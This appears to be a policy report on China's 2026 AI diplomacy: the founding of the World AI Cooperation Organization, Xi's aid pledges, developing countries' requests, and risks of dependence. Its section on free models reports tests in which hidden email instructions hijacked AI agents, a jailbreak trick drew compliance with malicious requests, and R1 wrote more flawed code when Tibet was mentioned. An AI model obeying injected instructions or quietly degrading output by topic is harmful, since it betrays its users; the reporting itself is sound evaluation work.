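In Shanghai, China added some figures and an organization that its speeches in Geneva had lacked. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Global Dialogue opened, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference there the next day. Besides the 5,000 training places, he promised AI centres with six regional blocs and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, but China was still setting it up, and the official summary of the agreement leaves out how members will vote and who will pay.

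### What did Xi propose?

Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, explained Xi's speech at a UN event in Xi'an in August. Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, divides China's position into four parts:

- On development, countries should share open-source technology and keep supply chains stable.
- On security, they should take AI's risks seriously and keep it under human control at all times.
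- On civilization, the "common values of humanity" should shape AI, which should help different cultures understand each other.
- On governance, countries should soon agree on a framework with broad support, and help the Global South so that AI does not create "new historical injustices".

Most of this repeats the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. The part on civilization addresses the practical problem that models learn mostly from text in a few languages, so their answers can be poorly suited to other countries. Sun said China supports countries that develop models in their own languages, but did not name any country or model. Sun also did not explain who decides what a country's culture requires, so a government could use the principle to demand that a model avoid certain subjects.

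Broad support is hard to win quickly. UN members took eleven months to turn the Global Digital Compact into rules for the Dialogue, which still cannot bind anyone. A smaller group can move faster, and China took WAICO from proposal to signed agreement in just under a year.

### AI centres with six regional blocs

Xi said AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo performance. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) lists the six blocs with which China will develop "AI application cooperation centers":

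- BRICS
- the African Union
- the Arab League
- the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
- the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes Russia, India, Pakistan and most of Central Asia
- the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States

The word "application" suggests that the centres will help people use AI in fields such as farming or health, more than help them build their own models. That could still be valuable. A ministry that wants to detect crop disease from photographs needs local pictures, people to label them and a model that runs on cheap phones, which it can adapt from an existing one.

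The six blocs overlap considerably. Egypt belongs to the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, so it could use three centres, while the Pacific island states belong to none of the six. At least the BRICS centre may build on earlier work, since Xi said at the group's Kazan summit in October 2024 that China had recently set up an AI centre for BRICS.

Neither Xinhua nor Science and Technology Daily's *China Contributes to Global AI Governance* (2026) gives a site, budget or opening date for any of the centres. The site matters most for the African Union, which has 55 members. African engineers could work at a centre in Addis Ababa or Nairobi for years without leaving the continent, whereas a centre in China would probably offer them only short visits.

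### What is MAZU?

According to Xinhua, Xi said China would help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system for warning people about dangerous weather.

A warning system of this kind generally combines weather observations with forecasts, works out where a storm or flood is likely, and alerts the weather service, which then warns the public. A trained AI model needs far less computing power to make the forecasts than a conventional simulation of the atmosphere, so it suits a country without a supercomputer. But forecasters still need readings from weather stations and radar, which many poor countries lack, and a warning helps only people who receive it in time and have somewhere safe to go.

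Neither Xinhua nor Science and Technology Daily names the 30 countries or says where MAZU already runs. If some of them already use it, fewer than 30 will be new users.

Even so, MAZU may be the easiest of Xi's promises to check. Anyone with the records can compare its warnings with the weather that followed, counting missed storms, false alarms and hours of notice. Accurate warnings wouldn't show that MAZU builds capacity, though. For that, a country's weather service must be able to correct the system's local errors and keep it running if Chinese support ends. If the service only receives alerts from a server abroad, they are still useful, but the supplier could withdraw them.

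### How China set up WAICO

The Chinese government proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at that year's World AI Conference, with its headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). On 17 June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that preparations were speeding up and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026).

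Before the signing in July, no country had formally announced that it would join the organization, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other 28 signatories may have negotiated the text in private or accepted a Chinese draft with few changes. Members would have more reason to feel that the organization belongs to them if they helped write its rules.

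Chinese officials describe WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organization on AI. That is accurate if it means a treaty-based body dedicated to AI. Governments had already cooperated on AI in looser groups, notably the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 and has its secretariat at the OECD.

After signing a treaty, a government usually has to confirm, through its own legal procedure, that it accepts the obligations. China was the first to do so, when the standing committee of its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would work to get the organization running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Xinhua.

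Russia followed within two weeks. On 18 November, the Russian state broadcaster's news site Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. Sputnik also reports that the decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

At least two of the 38 founding members had therefore accepted the agreement by late November. The others may take much longer, because many constitutions require a vote in parliament. China's speed shows commitment, as a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily said. But its ratification was never in much doubt, because China proposed the organization and will host it. Early ratification by members such as Indonesia, Tanzania or Brazil would be a better sign of demand for the organization.

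### Who has joined, and who has not?

The Next Web, citing Reuters, names six founders and counts ten more in Africa and twelve in Asia. These add up to 28, so the twelve in Asia probably do not include China. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table combines these counts with the signatories named in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

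| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and 8 others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | 10 countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |

That gives 37 members, one fewer than the 38 that Guo cited in November. The missing country presumably signed at another time.

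China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia, five of the world's ten most populous countries, have signed. WAICO's named signatories include no member of the G7 or the European Union. Several, including Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, are under American sanctions. But others are not opponents of the United States, such as Brazil and Indonesia, which are large democracies with many other partners.

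Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). In Geneva, Brazil's technology ambassador had described digital sovereignty as reducing dependencies, partly by buying from several suppliers. Joining WAICO fits that policy if Brazil uses Chinese technology alongside other countries' and membership doesn't make it more dependent on one supplier.

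About a fifth of the UN's members have signed, compared with the 143 that sponsored China's capacity-building resolution in 2024. The lower number may not disappoint Beijing, because joining an organization can bring fees, meetings and legal duties, while sponsoring a non-binding resolution requires almost nothing. More countries may also join later.

Mexico, Argentina and Colombia do not appear among the first 37 signatories. It is less clear whether India, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt signed. Neither the foreign ministry nor The Next Web names them as founders, but both leave out most of the Asian and African signatories.

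They also don't give any country's reasons for staying out, which may well differ. India has a border dispute with China and hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026. Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States and may not want to provoke it. Smaller governments may be waiting to see what membership would require of them. Countries outside WAICO could still benefit from the rest of China's offer, since Xi's regional centres are for blocs that include several of them. India belongs to two of these blocs and Mexico to one.

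### What will WAICO do?

Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, describes three tasks for WAICO. The first is to make AI technology and services easier to obtain through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is to match supply with demand among its members and support open-source development. The third is to support a stronger role for the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

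Matching supply with demand is the most distinctive of these. Suppose Laos wants software that can read chest X-rays. WAICO could find a developer, arrange a trial in a Lao hospital and help the health ministry compare the software's results with those of its own doctors. This would save a small country much of the work of finding a supplier and checking its claims.

Chinese companies would probably supply most of the technology, because no other known member has an AI industry of similar size. WAICO could still help buyers if it published prices, listed suppliers from outside its membership and let independent experts test the products. Without these measures, the matching service could become a sales channel for Chinese companies.

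According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the agreement, WAICO is an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims include cooperation and global governance of AI. The summary does not cover voting, funding, ratification or entry into force.

Voting rules will decide how much control China has over WAICO. If each member has one vote, the African members together will have many more votes than China. If votes depend on contributions, China could dominate. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank in Beijing, and has about a quarter of its votes, enough to block the most important decisions. WAICO is not a bank, and its principles include equality between countries, but that principle does not guarantee equal votes.

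A country that pays most of an organization's budget can also influence its priorities, even when it has only one vote. But if all members share the costs, the poorest countries, which WAICO is meant to help, may struggle to pay. China seems likely to provide the building and much of the early money, with other members also contributing.

The rule on entry into force determines when WAICO can legally begin work. Treaties usually take effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. WAICO has almost enough ratifications if that number is three, but it could take years to start if the number is 20.

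### What is in the chair's statement?

The conference also produced a 15-point *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which the Chinese news site Jiemian published. Like the co-chairs' summary from Geneva, it does not bind governments. Much of it is familiar, including its support for the 2024 capacity-building resolution, but some points go further than the Chinese speeches in Geneva.

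One addition is a suggestion that countries consider writing international trade rules for AI. The chair wanted these rules to keep supply chains stable and let companies from all countries compete fairly. Developing countries could benefit if the rules made it easier for them to sell AI services abroad. Rules against discrimination would also help Chinese companies that face bans in other countries.

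The chair also called for countries to recognise each other's AI standards. An AI product that passed a safety test in one country could then be sold in another without being tested again. This would save money for a country with no testing laboratory, but it would have to trust foreign testers, who might not have checked the product in the country's languages or under local conditions.

The statement is more cautious about open source than Li Lecheng was in Geneva. The chair encouraged open-source development "in a responsible manner", with protection for intellectual property and respect for companies' own choices. A Chinese company could therefore keep its next model closed without going against the statement.

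The chair was more specific about safety, warning that frontier models, the most advanced ones, could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair said leading companies should develop these models prudently and build in safeguards. AI agents should also have clear limits on what they may decide, and people should be able to trace the agents' actions. These requests are sensible but include no tests, thresholds or deadlines, so a company could claim to meet them without changing much.

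The statement covers personal information and workers' rights but does not mention human rights. It also leaves out the training places, the regional centres and MAZU, which suggests these are China's own promises, not commitments by the conference.

### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

Chinese officials say that WAICO will complement the UN. In September 2025, Ma said at the launch of the Global Dialogue that China looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between the two. In a speech eleven months later, Sun called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance and listed WAICO among China's contributions to the world.

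This position is coherent if the Global Dialogue and WAICO divide the work. The Dialogue is for discussion and has no money to train engineers or run trials in hospitals. WAICO could do some of that without taking anything away from the Dialogue. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is an encouraging precedent. It financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank, which critics had feared it would undermine.

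WAICO also differs from the "small circles" that China criticises. The chair's statement says that WAICO will be open to all countries, whereas a developing country cannot apply to join the G7. But countries that join later will have to accept rules that the founders agreed without them.

The critics' first concern is influence. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the Global South with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global governance. The Next Web reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process. On that description, WAICO mainly competes with the G7. It may also compete with the UN, depending on what it does about rules.

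If WAICO's members adopted a common safety standard for medical AI, companies would have to follow it to sell to hospitals in China, Indonesia and Brazil. When UN members later discussed the same subject, dozens of them would already have a standard they were reluctant to change. The UN would formally remain the main channel, but WAICO's members would have made much of the decision in Shanghai.

WAICO could also draw away people and money. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat who follows AI, and that person cannot attend every meeting. Zambia abstained in the November 2026 vote because poorer countries lacked support to take part in the UN Dialogue. If China paid for travel to Shanghai while the UN relied on voluntary donations for travel to New York, some governments would probably choose Shanghai.

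The concern is greater because UN members have arranged only one more session of the Global Dialogue, while WAICO is meant to be permanent. If the Dialogue ended, WAICO's members would have an obvious place to continue the discussion, even if China had done nothing to weaken the UN.

Some of WAICO's supporters want it to do more than help the UN with training. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Tokayev was a guest praising the host, and other members may want something more modest.

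The chair warned about fragmented AI governance and supported a central role for the UN, yet China founded another organization that same week. Economic Daily's commentary also cites fragmented governance and too little representation for developing countries as the background to WAICO. WAICO could well improve representation, but it can do less about fragmentation while the United States and the European Union stay outside.

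Xue Lan, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested a different remedy at the conference. Chen reports that Xue asked international organizations to help national AI governance systems work together. WAICO could help by building on existing standards, which would be less likely to divide countries than writing its own.

UN officials have been friendly towards WAICO. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, Xinhua reports. His deputy, Amina Mohammed, took part in the Xi'an event where Sun spoke. Neither fact shows that the UN regards WAICO as a partner in governing AI. The Secretary-General works for all member states and would be unlikely to criticise a new organization at its host's conference.

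Guterres also told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." All 193 UN members can already take part in the Global Dialogue. WAICO has 38 members and would need another 155, including the United States, to match that.

The chair's statement commits WAICO only to "maintain communication" with other international organizations and explore ways to cooperate. A formal agreement with the UN could go further. For example, it could commit WAICO to report to the Global Dialogue each year, use the Scientific Panel's evidence, and bring proposed global standards to the UN before WAICO's members adopt them. China could make its claim that WAICO complements the UN much easier to believe by proposing such an agreement while the organization is still taking shape.

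## Does China's offer match what developing countries asked for?

China's offer matches only part of what developing countries asked for in Geneva. It matches best on AI models, because Chinese companies release capable ones for free and people in many poorer countries already use them. China also meets a small part of the demand for skills. It has offered much less on money and computing power, partly because American export controls and a shortage of chips limit what it can supply.

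### What did developing countries ask for?

The Group of 77 (2026), for which Uruguay spoke, wanted capacity-building "beyond isolated training activities", technology transfer, fair access to data and digital infrastructure, and new ways to pay for all this. It proposed judging the Global Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. China aligns itself with this bloc, so it is fair to judge China's offer by the same standard.

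The South Centre, a research organisation in Geneva whose member governments include China's, made a tougher request. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for sharing knowledge and technology to be "mandated", which would bind Chinese companies as well as American ones. The resolution China led in 2024 instead left transfers to "mutually agreed terms". The South Centre also wanted countries to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, control how others mine it, and share in the profits.

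Individual governments stressed different shortages, according to the United Nations transcript of the plenary:

- Kenya's digital economy minister said that developing countries feel the divide in compute, data and language, and asked for fair financing of regional infrastructure.
- Lesotho's deputy prime minister said many African countries have data, but not in a form that AI systems can use. She proposed an international framework for organising it.
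- Eswatini's prime minister said small states "must not become mere consumers of technologies designed elsewhere". He wanted help with research, computing access and local innovation, and rules that countries can enforce.
- Costa Rica's science minister said that "access alone is not inclusion". Latin America and the Caribbean have about 8% of the world's people but attract 1% of global investment in AI.

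The table sets these requests against what China has offered.

| Need | What developing countries asked for | What China has offered |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Lasting support for universities, regulators and ministries | 5,000 training places over five years |
| Compute | Affordable access and regional infrastructure | Readiness to cooperate, with no amount |
| Data and languages | Usable public data and models that work in local languages | Cooperation on data, and free models that others can adapt |
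| Money | Predictable financing, including a Global Fund for AI | A "Digital South" fund of unknown size |
| A voice in standards | A part in writing rules and safety tests | Support for the UN, and membership of WAICO |

### Skills need somewhere to go

Training is of little use to a government that has no jobs for the people trained. According to the United Nations transcript, a Philippine speaker told the session on AI divides that her organisation had trained over 400,000 people across more than 60 local governments, 80 times the number of places China has promised. Many of those governments then had no budget to hire or deploy the trainees, a problem that more training could not solve.

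Egypt's representative said that training that leads nowhere "is a credential", and he wanted the UN to ask what every training proposal leads to. He described a national scheme that Egypt had paired with a platform for freelance work so that people could earn money from their new skills.

China could apply this idea within its 5,000 training places. Cambodia's minister asked for help with regulators' technical capacity. If China lent a regulator test equipment and kept a specialist available for a year after the course, it would come much closer to meeting the Group of 77's request than with a course alone.

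Another risk is that trained people emigrate. Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist on the Scientific Panel, accepted that some would and suggested planning for "brain circulation", in which they keep contributing from abroad. He also wanted companies to spend 0.5% to 1% of their profits on research, so that those who stay have worthwhile work. A Chinese-funded research post in Pretoria would do more to provide that work than two weeks of training in Shanghai.

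### Data that only the country itself can supply

Lesotho's deputy communications minister told the session on AI divides that data, more than compute, was the main barrier in his country. Public records there are scattered among systems that do not work together. The country has full network coverage, but only about half its people have internet access.

A Chinese company cannot easily fix this from outside. Someone in Lesotho has to decide which clinic records are reliable, match patients across databases and get permission to use the records. China could pay for that work or lend engineers, but it would then need to accept the South Centre's point that the country receiving the help controls the data afterwards, including whether copies may leave.

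Free models are more helpful with languages. Most languages lack the enormous amount of text needed to train a model from scratch, but adapting an existing model takes much less. In October 2025 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan research group, released two models called Sunflower for 31 Ugandan languages, both built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Alibaba had already done the expensive initial training, and Sunbird added knowledge of the languages without a Chinese ministry having to organise a programme.

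Small teams can also do some of this without a Chinese model. A speaker from Kyrgyzstan's High Technology Park told the plenary that its open speech model took six hours to train on eight chips and runs on an ordinary laptop. It supports more than 15 languages, including Kyrgyz. Speech is a narrower task than answering questions about law or medicine, but it may be more useful to people who cannot read.

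### Who would pay?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been trying to set up a common fund since 2025. Governments had asked him in the Global Digital Compact for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. In his July 2025 report, he aimed to bring every country to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In a later United Nations speech, Guterres said the ideas included charitable money, cheap loans, credits for computing time, fellowships and shared regional centres.

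UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion at a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He described this as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations.

The fund's $3 billion target, shared equally among about 130 developing countries, would come to $23 million each. That could pay for a good national team and a modest computing centre, but not for building frontier models. The acting head of UN Trade and Development told the Geneva session that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, companies spend the equivalent of the fund's target in less than a day and a half.

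In Geneva, Bangladesh, Nepal, Botswana and the South Centre all supported a global fund. Kenya had already, at the General Assembly, backed the search for voluntary financing, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*. Guterres urged governments in Geneva to back the fund but named none that had promised money. Neither Li Lecheng nor Jia Guide mentioned the fund. It is unclear whether China or any other government has pledged money since.

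China has supported the general idea through two groups it belongs to, the Group of 77 and the Group of Friends, which both asked for "innovative voluntary financing options". Because the financing is voluntary, a government can endorse the phrase and give nothing. A Chinese contribution of even $100 million would show much more commitment than another joint statement and put some pressure on richer countries to follow.

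Beijing has instead promised its own fund. In New York in September 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that China would create one within five years to support its "Digital South" initiative, according to MLex's *Chinese premier calls for global AI cooperation, pledges digital fund* (2025). The article gives no amount. China has until September 2030 to keep the promise, and it is unclear whether it has started. Neither Li Lecheng nor Jia mentioned the fund in Geneva ten months later.

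The two funds could work very differently. Many governments would presumably help run a UN fund, and a recipient could spend its grant with any supplier it chose. China alone would set the terms of the Digital South fund. It might give grants for open tenders, or it might lend money for Chinese servers, which the borrower would have to repay even if nobody used the servers. Beijing has not published the terms, so it is unclear which of Kenya's or Costa Rica's requests the fund would meet.

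Regional banks may move faster than either. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries in October 2026. African governments own a majority of the bank's shares, which gives them more say over its lending than they would have over a fund in Beijing.

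### How widely do developing countries use Chinese models?

Chinese models have spread quickly, though from a low base. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, estimates from website traffic that Chinese chatbots went from 3% to 13% of worldwide use within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Growth was strongest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. American services still had most of the market.

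Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's share of use was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American companies restrict their services in these countries or cannot easily sell them there. The report also estimates that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has reason to stress the threat it poses, but it also has unusually good data.

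Neither estimate covers people who download a model and run it themselves, because that leaves no trace on a company's website. Download counts give some idea of this use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of model downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. Download counts are also a rough measure, because one download can serve a whole ministry and a student may download ten models without using any of them.

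Cost explains some of the appeal. RAND estimated that Chinese models are priced at between a sixth and a quarter of comparable American ones. But prices per word can mislead, because a weaker model may need more words or more attempts to finish a task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that one small American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar results. A ministry should therefore compare Chinese and American models on its own work before assuming that the Chinese model saves money.

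### What is wrong with the free models?

One problem is censorship. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Users who run a model locally avoid the filtering in DeepSeek's app, but not the censorship trained into the model's weights.

Users with enough skill can change the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A university in Accra could do something similar, but a school that only installs the model would probably never notice which questions it avoids. These gaps hardly matter for software that reads crop photographs, but they matter a good deal for a history tutor.

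Security is a more general concern. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions, for example in an email, could make an AI agent abandon its user's task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using American frontier models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

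In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. An engineer in Lusaka would be unlikely to mention Tibet, but might not know which other subjects have the same effect.

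CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants countries to buy American products, and both sets of tests used models that DeepSeek has since replaced. The results are therefore poor evidence about any particular Chinese model in December 2026. They more strongly support the case for governments to test a free model before giving it access to email or public records.

Privacy depends on where the model runs, and DeepSeek's own app stores users' data in China. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff not to use either ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices.

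### Why can't China supply more computing power?

China is short of advanced AI chips itself. American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell there, stop Chinese designers from using the best foreign factories, and keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Output has probably grown since, but so has Chinese demand.

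A country that buys Huawei chips may also displease the US government. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching American export controls. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within about a day. The office gave no reason, so we can only guess whether American pressure played a part.

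Chinese AI companies could get around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and training models there. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

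The rule could affect developing countries. A data centre in Southeast Asia may have to choose between Chinese customers and new Nvidia chips. Chinese companies will have less computing power to spare for partners abroad, and new free models may also arrive more slowly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

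A data centre needs more than chips. The acting head of UN Trade and Development said it also needs reliable power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable data rules in the same place, and that investors go elsewhere if one is missing. Lesotho's deputy minister said some people there walk long distances to charge their phones. China makes most of the world's solar panels, which American chip controls do not cover, so it would find it easier to keep a promise to power small computing centres than a promise to supply chips. Countries could also use the electricity for other things.

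Others have offered to share computing power. The International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-backed group of research institutions, connected African researchers working on weather forecasts for farmers to supercomputers in Switzerland. The United Arab Emirates says it is investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips, to which governments, companies and charities would contribute, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool with several contributors would suit a small state because no single contributor could easily shut it down.

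### A voice in the rules

China's general position is closest to what developing countries want on who should write the rules. In Geneva, Uganda asked for developing countries to help shape AI rules, standards and systems, according to its Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Uganda Calls for AI Governance to Be Shaped with Developing Countries* (2026). The Group of 77 called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation. Chinese officials express similar views.

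Developing countries disagree more about what the rules should do. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough and wanted rules that people could audit, with remedies for those harmed. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", as Chen reports. China's proposals are mostly non-binding, so they are closer to Enkhbayar's view and would not give Eswatini the enforceable rules it asked for.

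Developing countries also need people who can use their formal right to take part. Technical standards bodies are already open to them, and they make up more than a third of the countries on the main international committee for AI standards, according to an official of the International Electrotechnical Commission. But a country that sends one person to occasional meetings has less influence than a company that sends ten engineers to every meeting. China could help by training standards experts from developing countries and paying for them to attend, even when they vote against Chinese proposals.

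### When does free help create dependence?

Almost every country will depend on someone else's AI. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, told the Geneva session that dependency exists in every sector and is a problem only when a country cannot manage it on its own terms. To test this, a speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British charity, suggested asking who owns the model and the data when a health ministry runs an AI system, and who can still run the system after the grant ends.

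Suppose a Chinese company gives a ministry a free chatbot that answers nurses' questions. The ministry is better able to act alone if it can do three things without the company's permission:

- keep the chatbot running if the company leaves or raises the price
- test it, find mistakes and correct them
- move to another model without losing its data or retraining all its staff

A downloaded model can pass all three tests. The ministry runs Qwen on its own server, keeps a set of nurses' questions with answers that local doctors have checked, and has two or three engineers who understand the system. If Alibaba stops releasing new models, the old one still works. The engineers can use the same questions to check whether a replacement does better.

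AI Singapore, a national research programme, has shown that switching models is possible. It based earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on American models from Meta and Google, then released one based on Qwen in November 2025. It could switch because it had its own language data and tests. Singapore is rich, though, and a poorer country would find it harder to keep the engineers.

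A free model can still make a country dependent on the company providing it if that company runs the model on its own cloud, holds the records and employs the only people who can repair it. A ministry using it pays nothing at first but cannot switch providers without rebuilding the service. Huawei chips could also make switching harder, even with a downloaded model, because they use different software from Nvidia's and moving between them takes work. Egypt's representative warned that an open model without local infrastructure or skills only moves the barrier "from cost to capability".

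Likewise, a course on how to test any AI model leaves an official freer to choose than a course on one company's product, but both would count equally towards China's 5,000 training places.

American suppliers do no better on this test when they provide a closed service. El Salvador's vice-president told the Geneva session that the country has given students and teachers 1.2 million laptops and tablets and uses Google Classroom in its public schools. Elon Musk's company xAI gives each pupil a free AI tutor, and Starlink, another Musk company, connects remote areas to the internet. These services may well help children the schools could not otherwise reach. But El Salvador cannot run the tutor without xAI, and a dispute with Musk could affect both the tutor and the internet connection.

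An American supplier can also cut off a customer because of a third government's decision. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court, but a smaller company in a smaller country might have waited longer.

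American companies that release open weights, such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, pass the test on the same terms as Alibaba. Free training needs the same scrutiny whoever pays for it. Google's charitable arm funds AI Ready ASEAN, a programme that by its own count has reached 8 million people in Southeast Asia. That is far more than China has promised, but the training may also make Google's products the ones people know best.

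The supplier's nationality still affects political risk. Washington has used export controls on AI chips more widely than Beijing, though Beijing also restricts some exports. A government that uses one American and one Chinese supplier is less exposed to restrictions by either country, provided its staff can move work between the suppliers. Before accepting anything free, it can also negotiate useful terms, such as a copy of the model, the return of all data in a standard format, and a yearly trial in which local staff run the service for a week without the supplier.

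## What does Beijing gain, and how do the United States and others respond?

China can help poorer countries with AI while serving its own interests. Scholars, officials and companies give five main explanations for its AI diplomacy: development, customers for Chinese companies, influence over technical standards, support at the UN, and opposition to American export controls. There is some evidence for each, but little to show which matters most. The United States rejects UN governance of AI and offers countries American technology and a place in its supply chains. The European Union supports the UN process but has also joined the American-led supply chain group. Several developing countries accept offers from both China and the United States. In September 2026, the two powers agreed to set up their own AI dialogue.

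Speeches reveal little about China's motives, because an official with any of these aims would probably give much the same speech. A more useful test is what China would do under each explanation when helping becomes expensive or awkward.

### Development

The view that China mainly wants to help other countries develop is most common among Chinese officials and scholars. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said in June 2026 that China runs regular exchanges and training to help developing countries fill gaps in technology, talent and governance, as Zhao reported. In the Fudan University report, Yao describes China as a supplier of AI as an "international public good". Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop people from using. Downloadable models fit that definition well, but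 training places and chips do not.

Yao also sets a higher standard than most officials do. In Yao's view, cooperation should go beyond equipment sales, platform access and short courses, and leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, language models and tools for testing safety.

China has not clearly sent most of its help to the countries that need it most, including those with small markets and little diplomatic weight. Nor has it clearly accepted commitments that require some sacrifice, such as paying into the UN's proposed AI fund or supporting the South Centre's call for mandatory technology sharing. China would do both if development were its main motive.

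Still, China has sustained unprofitable aid before. It has sent medical teams to Africa since 1963, starting with Algeria. Beijing was competing with Taiwan for diplomatic recognition at the time, so its motives were mixed even in this case.

### Customers for Chinese companies

American companies, which compete with Chinese ones for customers, tend to see China's AI outreach as a sales campaign. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Chinese subsidies let the country's AI companies undercut American ones on price. Chinese experts replied in the state press that the advantage came from open-source development.

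Free models can lead to sales without any government plan. Yao reports that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. DeepSeek earns no licence fee, but the chip supplier made a sale. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. If they are right, Chinese help comes mainly from companies, which need revenue.

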